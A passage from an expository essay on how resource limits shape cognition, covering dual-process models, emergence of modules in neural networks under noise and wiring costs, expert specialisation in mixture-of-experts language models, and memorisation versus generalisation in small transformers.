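| Snap answer | 0.65 | 2.60 | 13.00 | 5.42 |
| Brief thought | 0.30 | 2.70 | 15.50 | 6.17 |
| Long thought | −0.55 | 2.30 | 17.50 | 6.42 |

A person with only one method does best with long thought, which earns 6.42 points per decision. Someone who can switch between snap answers and long thought earns 6.92, and someone with all three methods earns 6.95. If choosing between methods takes away 0.1 points for each extra method, these scores become 6.42, 6.82 and 6.75, so two methods are best. If it takes away 0.6 points for each extra method, one method is best. One is also best if every decision is worth 20 points, because long thought is then always the best method.

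The best pair here leaves out the middle option. Similarly, Milli and colleagues found that whenever two systems were optimal, one was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate. Their 2021 paper adds that, under a plausible range of conditions, the fast system should not deliberate at all.

This comes closer to predicting structure than most resource-rational models, because the number of systems is a result and not an assumption. But Milli and colleagues define the systems only by how much computation they perform, so a single mechanism that could stop early or keep going would fit the definition as well as two separate ones. Psychologists disagree about which of these people have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recounts Osman's objection that the evidence fits a single system with continuously varying representations equally well, and warns against treating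 Systems 1 and 2 as sharply bounded modules. The calculation therefore supports two levels of effort, but doesn't show whether different parts of the brain provide them.

### Two networks with different penalties

A different approach is to train a system under a limit and see what forms inside it. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, did this with neural networks. Their starting point was a principle for choosing a model M of some data D. The best model minimises

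L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe how the data differ from the model's predictions. A model that memorises every detail has a long description, while one that is too simple needs a long list of corrections. The best model is in between, and usually generalises better to new data.

To apply this to behaviour, Moskovitz and colleagues built an agent from two recurrent networks, which have feedback loops that carry information from one moment to the next. The two networks have the same design and receive the same inputs. The default network assigns a probability to each action, written π₀. The control network then revises these probabilities to π, and the agent acts on π. Training maximises

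E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

where R is the total reward and λ sets the strength of the penalties. L(π₀) penalizes the default network for being complex, which the researchers implement by adding noise to its activations. L(π | π₀) penalizes the control network for departing from the default. Suppose the control network is certain about an action. If the default gave that action a probability of one half, the departure costs 1 bit. If the default gave it one eighth, the departure costs 3 bits.

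In one task, a cue indicated which of two goals in a grid the agent should reach, and one goal came up more often in training. The trained agent could reach either. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent went only to the more common goal, whatever the cue. They then measured which inputs the default network used and found that it had learned to ignore the cue it received. In an earlier study, a patient with damage to the front of the brain behaved similarly, setting out for a new place and ending up somewhere familiar.

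The Stroop task gave a comparable result. In this task, people see a colour word, such as "red" printed in blue, and must either read the word or name the colour of the print. Reading was more common in the agent's training, and the default network learned only to read. The control network had to override the default network to name a conflicting colour. The agent was slowest on these responses, as people are, because it needed more cycles of computation before one answer became probable enough.

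The division of labour was much less clear in a two-step task. The agent picked one of two options, each of which usually led to a different second stage, where it might receive a reward. An agent that has learned where each option usually leads should switch options if it reached a reward by a rare route, because the other option is more likely to lead back to that stage. A simpler agent repeats whatever it did before the reward. With carefully chosen settings, the control network behaved like the first agent and the default network like the second. But across most of the settings that Moskovitz and colleagues tried, each network showed a mixture of the two patterns, and either pattern could dominate in either network.

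The researchers count this flexibility in the theory's favour, since people and animals show mixed patterns too. But it is a drawback for predicting structure, because someone who knew only that the agent had a penalty on complexity could not have predicted which network would do what. The researchers also provided two networks from the start and penalized only one for its own complexity. Their experiments can therefore show how work divides between two parts under unequal limits, but not why a system would have two parts.

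Moskovitz and colleagues impose the penalty because simple defaults help an agent learn new tasks, not to represent a fixed shortage of computing resources. In their tests, the penalized agent learned to reach new goals faster than an agent of the same design without the penalty. A system with plenty of capacity might therefore still benefit from a simple default if it had little experience of each new task. The scarce resource would then be experience, and adding more units to the network wouldn't remove the benefit.

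### Heuristics from limited learners

The same kind of penalty can produce heuristics that psychologists had already found in people. Moskovitz and colleagues describe an earlier study, *Heuristics from Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022), which penalized a single recurrent network for the number of bits needed to implement its decision-making algorithm. The network chose between options with several attributes, much as a shopper compares phones by price, battery and camera. In conditions that favor looking at only one attribute, the penalized network came to rely mostly on one, as people did. Without the penalty, the network weighed the attributes more evenly, which was more accurate but required a more complex algorithm.

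No one programmed the heuristic into the network, so this is fairly strong evidence that a limit on complexity can produce a heuristic. The measure of success was how unevenly the network's choices depended on the attributes, from 0 for equal weight on all of them to nearly 1 for a single attribute. This measures behaviour, which could have more than one internal cause. A network could depend on one attribute because it processes only that attribute, or because it processes all of them and discards most of the information at the end.

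Moskovitz and colleagues gave the task to their two-network agent and examined its internals. With a strong penalty for departing from the default, the agent used the one-attribute heuristic. When they weakened the penalty, the agent began to weigh all the attributes in its choices, but its default network still used only one. There is a loose parallel in people. Brain imaging shows that areas associated with detecting conflict become active when someone overrides a tempting but wrong answer.

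Limits can also affect which facts a person considers. Lieder and Griffiths review an analysis by Icard and Goodman, which found that when people reason about causes, it is often best to ignore all but the one to three most relevant variables. The analysis explains why people overlook alternative causes more when they predict what will happen than when they work out why something happened. This prediction about representation is more specific than the general claim that busy people take shortcuts.

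### Subgoals

People also make hard problems manageable by breaking them into parts. Standard decision theory gives no reason for this, because an agent with unlimited computation could score every possible outcome and choose the best series of actions directly. Lieder and Griffiths point out that a goal saves computation, because someone who plans backwards from it can ignore the situations and actions that don't lead to it, which are most of them. They present this as a promising explanation and leave a full theory of goal-setting to later work.

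Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, notes that any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little pattern that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers instead memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work through intermediate stages, such as completing one side. Their methods take around 50 moves, about 30 extra, but fit in a small booklet. The column method of addition similarly saves people from memorising a table of every sum.

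The example shows that subgoals suit a limited brain, but it's weaker evidence that limits produce them, because people designed these methods on purpose and most solvers learn them from someone else. Experiments in which people have to break up a problem for themselves are more informative. In a 2015 model by Huys and colleagues, people split long problems into shorter ones so that they can reuse earlier sequences of actions. The best split depends on both how much planning this saves and how much it worsens their choices, which it sometimes does. Keramati and colleagues found in 2016 that people also change how they combine planning with habit depending on how much time they have, so this structure varies from one decision to the next, unlike a fixed set of subgoals.

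### Can the limits be chosen to fit the behaviour?

Step 5 of the method allows researchers to change the assumed limits when a prediction fails. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis versus resource-rational humans*, argues that this makes it too easy to conclude that people are rational. For most experimental tasks, a researcher can find some set of assumptions that makes the behaviour look close to optimal. For example, people tend to give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter tells them. The same choices could result from making the best decision based on a distorted internal record of the probabilities, or from making a poor decision based on a more accurate record.

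Rahnev's remedy is to fix each person's limits in advance and leave the model no adjustable parameters, which very few papers do. Rahnev also notes that people fall short of the optimum even in simple laboratory tasks. According to Rahnev, no one could calculate the truly optimal strategy, because it depends on every environment that a person and their ancestors have experienced.

In their response, Lieder and Griffiths accept most of this. They say they assume optimality only to search through possible mechanisms, and that its successes show the assumption is useful, not that it is true. They want researchers to measure mental limits independently. Where that is impossible, they recommend judging a model by how well it predicts things it wasn't designed to explain. The new betting strategy meets that standard, but a model whose limits were adjusted to reproduce a familiar bias does not.

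This is a reasonable defence of the method as a source of hypotheses, but it is a concession that a known limit does not by itself tell us what the mechanism is. Lieder and Griffiths also suggest that researchers can infer the limits by assuming optimality. That may be the only practical option for some mental abilities, but the data used to infer the limits can't then count as evidence of optimality.

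Some predictions fail, which shows that the method can be proved wrong. When people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, the model gives the optimal amount of evidence to collect before answering. Holmes and Cohen found that people collect more than this, which was surprising because psychologists often conclude that people decide too quickly.

A related complaint is that theorists can count anything as a limit. Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020), in *The importance of constraints on constraints*, point out that the limit is on time in models of decisions, on storage in models of memory, and on the effort of communicating in models of language. If each area has its own limit, they argue, the theories have little in common and could become "just-so" stories. They propose using a single limit instead, on how much information can pass through a mental process. If that limit is low, for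 example, someone who sees a picture of a boy eating an apple will remember that a boy was eating an apple but forget the finer details.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that this works well for representations, but that some limits, such as limits on time rather than memory, restrict how much computation a mind can do with a representation. They seem right, at least when the aim is to predict an algorithm. An information limit, for instance, can't favour the column method of addition over a table of sums. But keeping several kinds of limit means that researchers need separate evidence for each one.

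In *Holistic resource-rational analysis*, Haas and Klein (2020) object that resource-rational models usually take one mental process at a time, even though processes compete for the same resources. This is the objection that matters most for predicting the structure of a whole mind. For example, remembering a three-digit number is easy, and so is simple mental arithmetic, but doing both at once is hard. Studying either task alone would not reveal the conflict. Haas and Klein point out that similar competition occurs as a child learns, when two languages share brain circuits, and over evolution, when new abilities reuse old mechanisms. A model of a single process has to include these effects as adjustable parameters, which again lets many mechanisms fit the data.

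Lieder and Griffiths welcome the proposal and defend studying one part at a time as a starting point. They also cite work by Musslick, Segev and colleagues that deals with competition directly. In those models, two tasks interfere because they share representations, which speeds up learning. A mind that kept every task separate could do more at once but would need more experience to learn each task. If that is correct, the best degree of separation depends on whether a mind is more limited by learning time or by how much it can do at once, and a study of one task could not show this.

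Davis and Marcus think the whole project explains too little. In *Computational limits don't fully explain human cognitive limitations* (2020), they note that people can recognise hundreds of faces from school decades later but can't remember a ten-digit passport number. Ordinary people do much better with memory tricks, so the brain's hardware doesn't make this weakness unavoidable. Lieder and Griffiths agree that hardware alone doesn't explain it, and suggest that human memory suits the problems our ancestors faced, which involved social life but not long numbers. They add that a mechanism that works best on average can still fail badly in particular cases.

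Both replies are plausible, but the first also lets the theorist choose the environment. Nobody can measure the ancestral environment very precisely, so a prediction of human memory from its limits also depends on a historical reconstruction, and an error in the reconstruction could be mistaken for an error about the limits.

### What carries over to AI

Some of these difficulties are smaller for AI. A developer knows how many parameters and layers a network has, how much data it was trained on and what the training program rewarded. Researchers can change one limit, retrain the network and compare the results, which no one can do with a brain. They can also remove a part, as Moskovitz and colleagues did with their control network. Rahnev's demand that the limits be fixed in advance is easy to meet when the limits are part of the design.

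Other parts of the method remain hard. Step 2 requires a list of algorithms that the system could run, and knowing how many layers a transformer has doesn't provide that list. The method also assumes that the system has adapted well to its task. Lieder and Griffiths warn that adaptation shapes a mechanism only to the extent that performance depends on it. They were writing about evolution and human learning, but the same is true of gradient descent.

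Even if the method works for AI, it may give different answers than it does for humans. Griffiths argues that human intelligence has its particular form because of three limits: people have limited time to learn, a single brain with fixed processing power, and no way to copy what they know directly into someone else. These limits respectively favour learning from few examples, breaking problems into parts, and passing on knowledge through language and teaching, all of which we regard as typically human.

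Machines can escape all three limits to some extent. A person has well under a million hours of experience to learn from. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of non-stop speech. Developers can add processors to a hard problem and copy what one system has learned straight into another. There is less reason to expect a machine without the human limits to develop the human solutions. In the invented example with snap answers and long thought, cutting the penalty for thinking to a tenth makes long thought the best method even for a 1-point decision, which removes the reason for having two systems.

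Griffiths makes the same argument about subgoals. A system with enough computation could plan all the way to its final goal without them. Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because they couldn't see what the moves were for. Griffiths attributes this to the systems choosing moves for a small expected advantage many steps later. The example is inconclusive because Go programs have limits too. No computer can search every line of Go to the end, so a program might use subgoals that human players don't recognise.

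Machines that face human limits should think more like us. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe that has to act alone, save power and manage with a slow connection to Earth. Most AI systems fall between the probe and a machine with no resource limits, and the same system can face very different limits in training and in use. A language model can train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but in use it has only a fixed number of layers to compute each token. We can therefore infer little about such a model from people's need to learn from few examples, but perhaps more from their need to answer quickly.

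## Which limits make a network divide into modules?

The human brain has regions that do different jobs, and biologists usually attribute them to limits on wiring and energy. Artificial networks don't have those limits unless someone adds them, so researchers can add one at a time, retrain the network and see whether it divides into modules. The results depend partly on what the researchers count as a module.

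### How to measure modularity

The usual measure of structural modularity is Q, which compares the connections inside modules with the number that chance would produce. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman compute it as

Q = (1/M) Σ (A_ij − P_ij), over all pairs of units i and j in the same module

M is the total number of connections, and A_ij is 1 if units i and j are connected and 0 if they aren't. P_ij is the probability of that connection in a network with random wiring where each unit keeps its number of connections. Suppose a network has two modules of equal size, with every possible connection inside each module and a fraction p of the possible connections between them. Then

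Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when p = 1, because the two modules are really one. It is 0.5 when p = 0, the highest possible value for two equal modules. For g equal modules the highest value is 1 − 1/g, so Q isn't directly comparable between networks with different numbers of modules.

Usually nobody knows the modules in advance, so a program tries many ways of dividing the network and keeps the one with the highest Q. *Modularity maximization considered harmful* describes two faults in this method. The method finds modules in chance patterns, and it misses real modules because it can't find more than √(2E) of them in a connected network with E connections. In a test network with 30 modules, it found 18.

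Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, used spectral clustering instead. They compared the incoming weights of every pair of units in a layer, ignoring plus and minus signs, and put the similarities in a matrix S. They then calculated

L = I − D⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix and D contains the total of each row of S. Each eigenvalue of L near 0 indicates one cluster of units that share their inputs. For example, if two units read only the first input and two read only the second, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so there are two clusters. If all four units read both inputs equally, the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and there is only one cluster. In real networks the values are less tidy, so the researchers look for the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues.

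Both methods examine connections, which don't show what a group of units does. Two strong connections can cancel each other out, for example. Béna and Goodman therefore used three tests of function. They trained a separate small network on one module's activity to find out what information it contained. They silenced a module and measured the drop in performance. They also held one input fixed while varying the other and checked how much the module's activity changed.

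Neuroscientists use a stricter standard called double dissociation. Damage to one part must impair one ability and spare a second, and damage to another part must do the reverse. The result still depends on what the experimenter counts as a part. Suppose one unit carries the sum of two signals, x₁ + x₂, and another carries their difference, x₁ − x₂. Silencing either unit damages both signals, but removing the sum of the two units' activities removes only x₁.

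Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such combinations in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared two of the tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks whose units used the tanh function, which levels off at high and low values, sets of individual units scored 0.00 for double dissociation. Sets of combined units scored 0.37 when the researchers allowed only rotations, and 0.47 when they allowed a wider range of combinations. Anyone who tested only single neurons would have concluded that these networks had no modules. In networks whose units used the softplus function instead, individual units already scored 0.59.

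### Few connections, little specialisation

Béna and Goodman built two modules of 25 units and gave each one a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. In an efficient network, each module could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd.

The modules barely specialised even when Q was above 0.4. Scores on all three tests of function rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. The formula for Q helps to explain this. Q is above 0.4 whenever p is below about 11%, which for modules of this size still allows 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. That is far more than the task needs, so each module can receive a lot of information about the other's digit.

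Tighter limits produced more specialisation, but which limit mattered depended on the design. When each module saw only its own digit, the number of connections between modules mattered most. When both modules saw both digits, the size of the modules mattered most, and they specialised once one module was too small to recognise both digits alone. In environments where the two digits were usually the same, the modules didn't specialise, because recognising one digit was usually enough to identify the other.

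Specialisation also changed during a calculation. Modules with many connections between them started out specialised but lost most of that specialisation as soon as they exchanged information. The same part of a network can therefore count as a functional module at one step and not at the next.

Groups of units can also take on different functions before their connections separate. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) penalized two groups of units for carrying the same information. The tasks included remembering two independent bits and separating a mixture of two chaotic signals. The groups took on clearly different functions, but their connections became only moderately separate, and did so later in training.

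*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes an opposite case. If a network starts with large output weights, training effectively changes only those weights, and the activity of the hidden units shows no modules. The modular pattern exists only in how each unit's incoming weights relate to its outgoing ones, so it can't be found by recording activity alone.

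### Changing goals and costly connections

One of the two classic explanations for modules is changing goals rather than a resource limit. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved tiny neural networks to recognise patterns on a grid 4 pixels wide and 2 pixels high. In each cycle, a program made random changes to a population of networks and kept the ones that scored well. When the goal was always to detect a pattern on the left and another on the right, the networks did not divide into modules. When the goal switched every few cycles between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks developed a module for each side and a small final part that combined their answers. Only this final part had to change with the goal. Kashtan and Alon suggested that changing goals lead evolution to networks that are good at one goal and only a few changes away from being good at the other, and that modular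 networks have this property.

A team at the AI Safety Camp in 2022, mentored by John Wentworth, tried to turn this idea into a selection theorem. Their *Selection Theorems* posts on modularity define a change of goal as modular if some good network for the old goal and some good network for the new one differ only inside one module. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights in ten equal modules. After a modular change, training only needs to search over the 100 weights in one module. In a tangled network, changing any weight may affect everything, so training has to search over all 1,000.

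The argument has a gap, which the team noticed when they tried to repeat the 2005 experiment. Their networks came out tangled whether or not the goals varied, under a wide range of settings. This wasn't an exact replication, because they used a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon for choosing which networks reproduced. But they also saw why the result could be expected: a tangled network might need even fewer changes than a modular one for a particular switch between goals, and repeating that switch many times would select for that network. They proposed using a long series of related goals and never repeating one.

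The definition of a modular change is also too broad. If a network needs only 10% of its weights, two networks could share the 90% that do nothing, and almost any change of goal would then count as modular. So the project plausibly explained why modules help a system adapt, but did not prove that training or evolution will produce them.

The other classic explanation is a resource limit. In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson used nearly the same recognition task with a fixed goal. Networks evolved for performance alone became tangled, while those evolved for both performance and few connections became modular. When the researchers changed "and" to "or" once, the modular networks adapted faster. This suggests that modules may form because selection favors few connections, and only later prove useful for adapting. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*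 (Salatiello, 2026) lists changing goals and selection for few connections as separate causes, and both could have operated in biological evolution.

Evolution can also add modules by copying existing parts. The simulations in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* modeled networks that grew this way. Each copy made the network worse at first. Small networks recovered quickly but large ones took longer, so a modular design that would eventually perform better might die out before it recovers.

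In brains, long connections take up more space and use more energy than short ones. Achterberg and colleagues (2023) gave each unit of a recurrent network a position in space and penalized long connections during training. Their networks became modular, and Salatiello notes that they also had low average activity and units that responded to several things at once, as many neurons do. But Béna and Goodman point out that experiments of this kind needed an extra penalty or optimisation step before modules appeared, so the length of connections may not be enough by itself to produce them.

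*Growing Brains* (2023) compared two penalties in networks trained on 84 cognitive tasks. With a penalty on long connections, neurons with similar functions ended up near one another. With a penalty on the size of all weights, regardless of length, the neurons were no better ordered than in a random shuffle. The difference is not very surprising, because the measure was based on the neurons' positions and the second penalty did not depend on them. But it does mean that "connections are limited" is too vague to predict much, since limiting their length and limiting their total strength had different effects in networks trained on the same tasks.

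### Noise that grows with activity

Brains also have unreliable signals, and the random variation in a neuron's firing tends to grow with its firing rate. Qian and colleagues tested whether noise of this kind produces modules. Their network had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. Each output was a different, randomly generated function of a single input:

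y = [f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂), f₃(x₃), f₄(x₄)]

The network could solve this by keeping four separate channels throughout. But it could also mix the inputs in the early layers and unmix them later, and there are far more ways to do that.

During training, the researchers added noise to each hidden unit's activation h, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ²|h|^α, where σ = 0.1. When α = 0, the noise is additive, meaning that every unit gets the same amount. When α = 1, the variance is proportional to activity, as in a Poisson process, a common model of how neurons fire. When α = 2, the noise is multiplicative, meaning that its typical size is proportional to activity. For a unit with an activation of 4, the typical size of the noise is 0.1 when α = 0, 0.2 when α = 1 and 0.4 when α = 2.

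Networks with no noise or additive noise were tangled. With Poisson or multiplicative noise, the networks divided into four modules, one for each function.

The reason comes from how noise reaches the output. In a network with one hidden layer, noise in hidden unit j reaches output k after multiplication by the weight W_kj. Squaring these errors, averaging over the noise and adding them up gives

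extra error = σ² Σ W_kj² |h_j|^α

When α = 0, the activity term disappears, leaving only the sum of squared weights. Additive noise therefore has the same effect as weight decay, a standard training penalty on squared weights. Mixing channels doesn't change the sum of squared weights. For example, suppose two hidden units carry x₁ and x₂ separately, and each connects to its own output with a weight of 1. The squared weights add up to 2. If the units instead carry (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, each output needs both units, with weights of 1/√2 or −1/√2. The four squared weights are each ½, so they also add up to 2.

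When α is above 0, the activity of the units also matters. In the simplest case, activations can't go below zero and each input is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. A unit that carries only x₁ needs a baseline of 1 to stay above zero, while one that carries (x₁ + x₂)/√2 needs a baseline of √2, because both inputs are sometimes close to −1 at once. Mixed units are therefore more active on average, and their noise adds more error. The table gives the average extra error for the two signals, in multiples of σ².

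| Noise | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (α = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson (α = 1) | 2 | 2.83 |
| Multiplicative (α = 2) | 2.67 | 4.67 |

Qian and colleagues used slightly different units, which let through a tenth of any negative total, and they could derive the nonlinear case only approximately. To check their reasoning, they removed the noise and added Σ W²h² to the loss as a penalty. This produced the same four modules, but weight decay did not.

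In the same example, separate units are a worse choice if x₁ and x₂ never reach their extremes together, so that |x₁| + |x₂| never exceeds 1. A mixed unit then needs a baseline of only 0.71, while a separate unit still needs 1, so mixing produces less error. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) develops a general theory of this kind, in which signals go to separate units if the combinations that occur are "sufficiently spread". So to predict modules, we also have to know which extreme combinations the environment contains, and a list of the system's limits doesn't include them.

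Noise also did not produce modules in a linear network, where each unit passes on its weighted total. Qian and colleagues trained one without baselines to copy its four inputs under multiplicative noise, and its units still mixed the inputs. With this noise, the extra error in the two-signal example is proportional to x₁² + x₂² whether or not the units mix the signals. The one exception was a linear network with Poisson noise, which formed modules if only one input was active at a time. Mixing then spreads a single signal over two noisy units, which raises the error by 41% in the two-signal example.

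Among nonlinear networks, those with tanh or sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, became less modular than those with units whose outputs keep rising. But dropout, a common training method that randomly switches off units, produced modules. If each unit is switched off with probability q, the resulting noise has variance qh², where h is the unit's activity, so it grows with activity as multiplicative noise does.

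In a small network with little spare capacity, stronger noise made the connections more modular but the answers less accurate, even when the researchers turned the noise off for the test. They chose σ = 0.1 because it was close to the point that balanced modularity and accuracy.

The amount of data required is a bigger obstacle. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, the network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input makes no difference. The number of examples needed grows roughly as D · m^D, where D is the number of inputs and m is the number needed for one input. If m were 10, four inputs would take about 40,000 examples and eight would take about 800 million. A network that had the right modules from the start could learn all the functions from about m examples. Qian and colleagues suggest that this is why brains form many of their modules early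 in life under genetic guidance, after evolution has done the search that requires so much data.

They also tested whether built-in modules help networks generalize, by training networks on two opposite quarters of a bell-shaped surface and testing them on the other two. A network with a separate channel for each of its two inputs usually did almost as well on the new quarters as on the old ones, while a fully connected network did much worse. In two or three of 20 runs, however, the modular network learned a different surface that fitted the training data equally well.

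These experiments are the clearest case of a resource limit producing a specific internal structure. The researchers saw which kinds of noise produced modules before they could explain why, but their explanation then correctly predicted that units whose outputs level off would weaken the effect. However, they gave the network a task that splits perfectly into four parts. Few real tasks split so cleanly, and for most of them nobody knows how many parts to look for.

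### When a network can do without modules

Modules can also form without noise or a penalty on connections. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) studied tasks where the right response depends on the situation. For example, a shopper who wants a banana now should choose a ripe one, but a shopper who wants it later in the week should avoid ripe ones.

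The final layer of their network could only add up weighted activations. If one input unit represents "ripe" and another represents "for now", no weighted sum of the two gives the right choice in both situations, so the hidden layer has to combine them. One solution is for one group of hidden units to be active only when the banana is for now, and another only when it is for later. But if the input already has a unit that responds only to ripe bananas for now, the final layer can use that unit directly, and there is less need to divide the hidden layer.

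The experiments fitted this reasoning. Distinct groups of neurons formed mainly when the input was low-dimensional, with each feature varying separately. When the input was high-dimensional, with units for many specific combinations of features, the result depended on how many tasks the network had to learn. Some networks developed modules only in combinations of units, like those Saha and colleagues found, and others had no modular structure.

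Doing without modules can take a lot of capacity, which is a limited resource. A modular network needs a number of dimensions proportional to the number of features. The number grows exponentially for a network that represents every combination of features, so 20 yes-or-no features would take about a million dimensions. But such a network can learn any classification of its inputs with only a simple final layer.

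Which of these is better also depends on what the system has to learn next. In *When and why modular representations emerge* (2026), Johnston and Fusi report that modular networks learned related tasks faster, while networks without modules learned unrelated tasks faster. So if a system has to keep learning, its current task and limits may not determine its best structure.

*Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) compared a network with built-in modules to one without. One network had 50 recurrent units in a single group, and the other had two separate groups of 25, one for each task. Both learned the first task, then the second, then returned to the first. When training started with large weights, which tends to keep activity high-dimensional, the two networks performed about equally well and had similar internal representations.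 The modules made a difference only when the starting weights were small. In that case, the modular network used overlapping representations for similar tasks and separate ones for dissimilar tasks, while the single-group network did not.

The starting weights changed both the course of training and the number of dimensions, so dimensionality may not be the cause, as Korte and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment still shows that a choice unrelated to the task or the size of the network can determine whether its modules matter.

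### Which of these limits do language models face?

Ordinary language-model training includes few of the limits that produced modules in these experiments. It doesn't penalize long connections, because a unit's position within a layer has no meaning. It also doesn't limit the number of connections, unless developers force most weights to zero to make the model easier to interpret. Developers often use weight decay, but Qian and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't help separate channels.

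Activity-dependent noise is mostly absent too. Dropout would add it, but many recent large models train without dropout. Rounding errors also grow with the size of the number being rounded, but in a 16-bit format common in AI training they are at most about 0.4% of that number, while the noise in Qian and colleagues' multiplicative condition was typically 10%.

It is harder to say whether language models are in the low-dimensional or the high-dimensional case. A large model represents each token with thousands of numbers, many more than the networks in Johnston and Fusi's experiments used. But text also has far more features than their tasks did, and which case applies depends on the number of dimensions relative to the number of features.

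Yet large language models do have functional modules, as Han and colleagues found when they overwrote the neurons that mattered most for each task. Since the usual limits were missing, the variety of the training text is a more likely cause. Predicting computer code, conversation and arithmetic is similar to Kashtan and Alon's changing goals, because the tasks share some skills but not others. Salatiello suggests that the same effect may explain why training on several tasks makes image networks and recurrent networks more modular. This explanation is still a guess for language models. Researchers could test it by training the same model on narrow and on varied text, with and without activity-dependent noise, and repeating the overwriting experiment on each version.

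Saha and colleagues looked for a finer division, between grammar and meaning, in language models of 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different forms, and pairs with the same grammatical pattern but different words. They searched for one part of the model's activity where sentences with the same grammar were close together, and another where sentences with the same meaning were. A score of 0 means both parts were equally good at finding a match, and 1 means only the intended part could find it. In one model, parts made of individual neurons scored 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning. Parts made of rotated combinations of neurons scored 0.85 and 0.67.

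This is weaker evidence of function than Han and colleagues' result, because it shows which sentences have similar representations, not which abilities fail when a part is missing. The two results could both be true, since broad domains may depend on different neurons while grammar and meaning share neurons and separate only in combinations of them. The difference between the results could instead come from the models' sizes, which varied greatly.

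Developers of mixture-of-experts models impose both a limit and a set of modules. Each layer contains several blocks of units, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. This saves computation because, as Salatiello explains, only the chosen experts run. The experts in a layer have no direct connections to one another, so one might expect each to specialize in its own subject.

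Béna and Goodman's results suggest otherwise. In their experiments, modules with shared inputs specialised only when each was too small to do the whole job, and all the experts in a layer draw on the same stream of information. Evidence from two 2024 models fits this. Mixtral had eight large experts per layer and used two for each token. Its developers found almost the same mix of experts in use for biology abstracts as for philosophy papers, and the choice of expert seemed to depend more on syntax, such as indentation in code. OLMoE had 64 small experts per layer and used eight for each token, and its developers found much clearer specialisation by subject. The two models also differed in training data and methods, so expert size may not be the reason for the difference in specialisation.

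## When do networks learn a general rule, and when do they store answers?

The experiments on modules show how a network divides up its work, but not how each part computes its answers. A part that handles addition could store the sums it has seen, or it could apply a rule that also works for new sums, like the column method. Either approach can fit the training examples perfectly. Which one the network learns depends on its size, the amount and variety of its data, and how long it trains.

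### Simplicity bias

Training tends to find solutions with short descriptions before more complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given result. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a record of a million coin tosses has no pattern, so its shortest program is about a million bits long. A rule's description stays the same length however many examples it covers, while a list of unrelated answers gets longer with every entry.

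Theorists express this by assigning each solution Q a probability proportional to 2^(−K(Q)), so each extra bit of complexity halves its probability. Moskovitz and colleagues deliberately penalized their default network for complexity. According to the simplicity bias claim, ordinary training acts as if it had a similar penalty. One explanation, proposed by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis in 2018, is that far more weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to find a simple one.

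### Three tasks and two predictors

A simple solution may be less accurate, so training involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses this trade-off to predict what small transformers learn. Its method comes from rational analysis, which resource-rational analysis grew out of, and treats simplicity bias and slow learning as the network's limits.

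The experiments tested in-context learning, in which a network adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights. Each experiment trained a transformer on sequences drawn from a fixed set of D randomly generated tasks, then compared its outputs with those of two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor treats every sequence as coming from one of the D training tasks. The generalising predictor uses only the wider distribution that the tasks came from.

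| Setting | What the network predicts | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The next ball from an unknown urn | Averages the training urns, with more weight on those likely to produce the balls so far | Counts the balls so far and adds one to the count for each type |
| Linear regression | The next output of an unknown linear formula, plus noise | Averages the training formulas, with more weight on those that fit the examples | Fits a new formula to the examples |
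| Classification | The label of a noisy copy of an item from earlier in the sequence | Compares the item with those in the training set and recalls a label | Compares the item with those in the sequence and copies a label |

Suppose there are only two training urns of red and blue balls, one 90% red and the other 20% red. The network sees red, red, blue. The first urn is about 2.5 times as likely as the second to produce these draws, so the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 70%. The generalising predictor adds one to each count, making three reds and two blues, and gives red a probability of 60%. The memorising predictor does better on average if the balls come from one of the two training urns. But if they come from a new urn that is half red, the memorising predictor will eventually assign nearly all its probability to the second urn and give red a probability of about 20%,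 while the generalising predictor's estimate will approach 50%.

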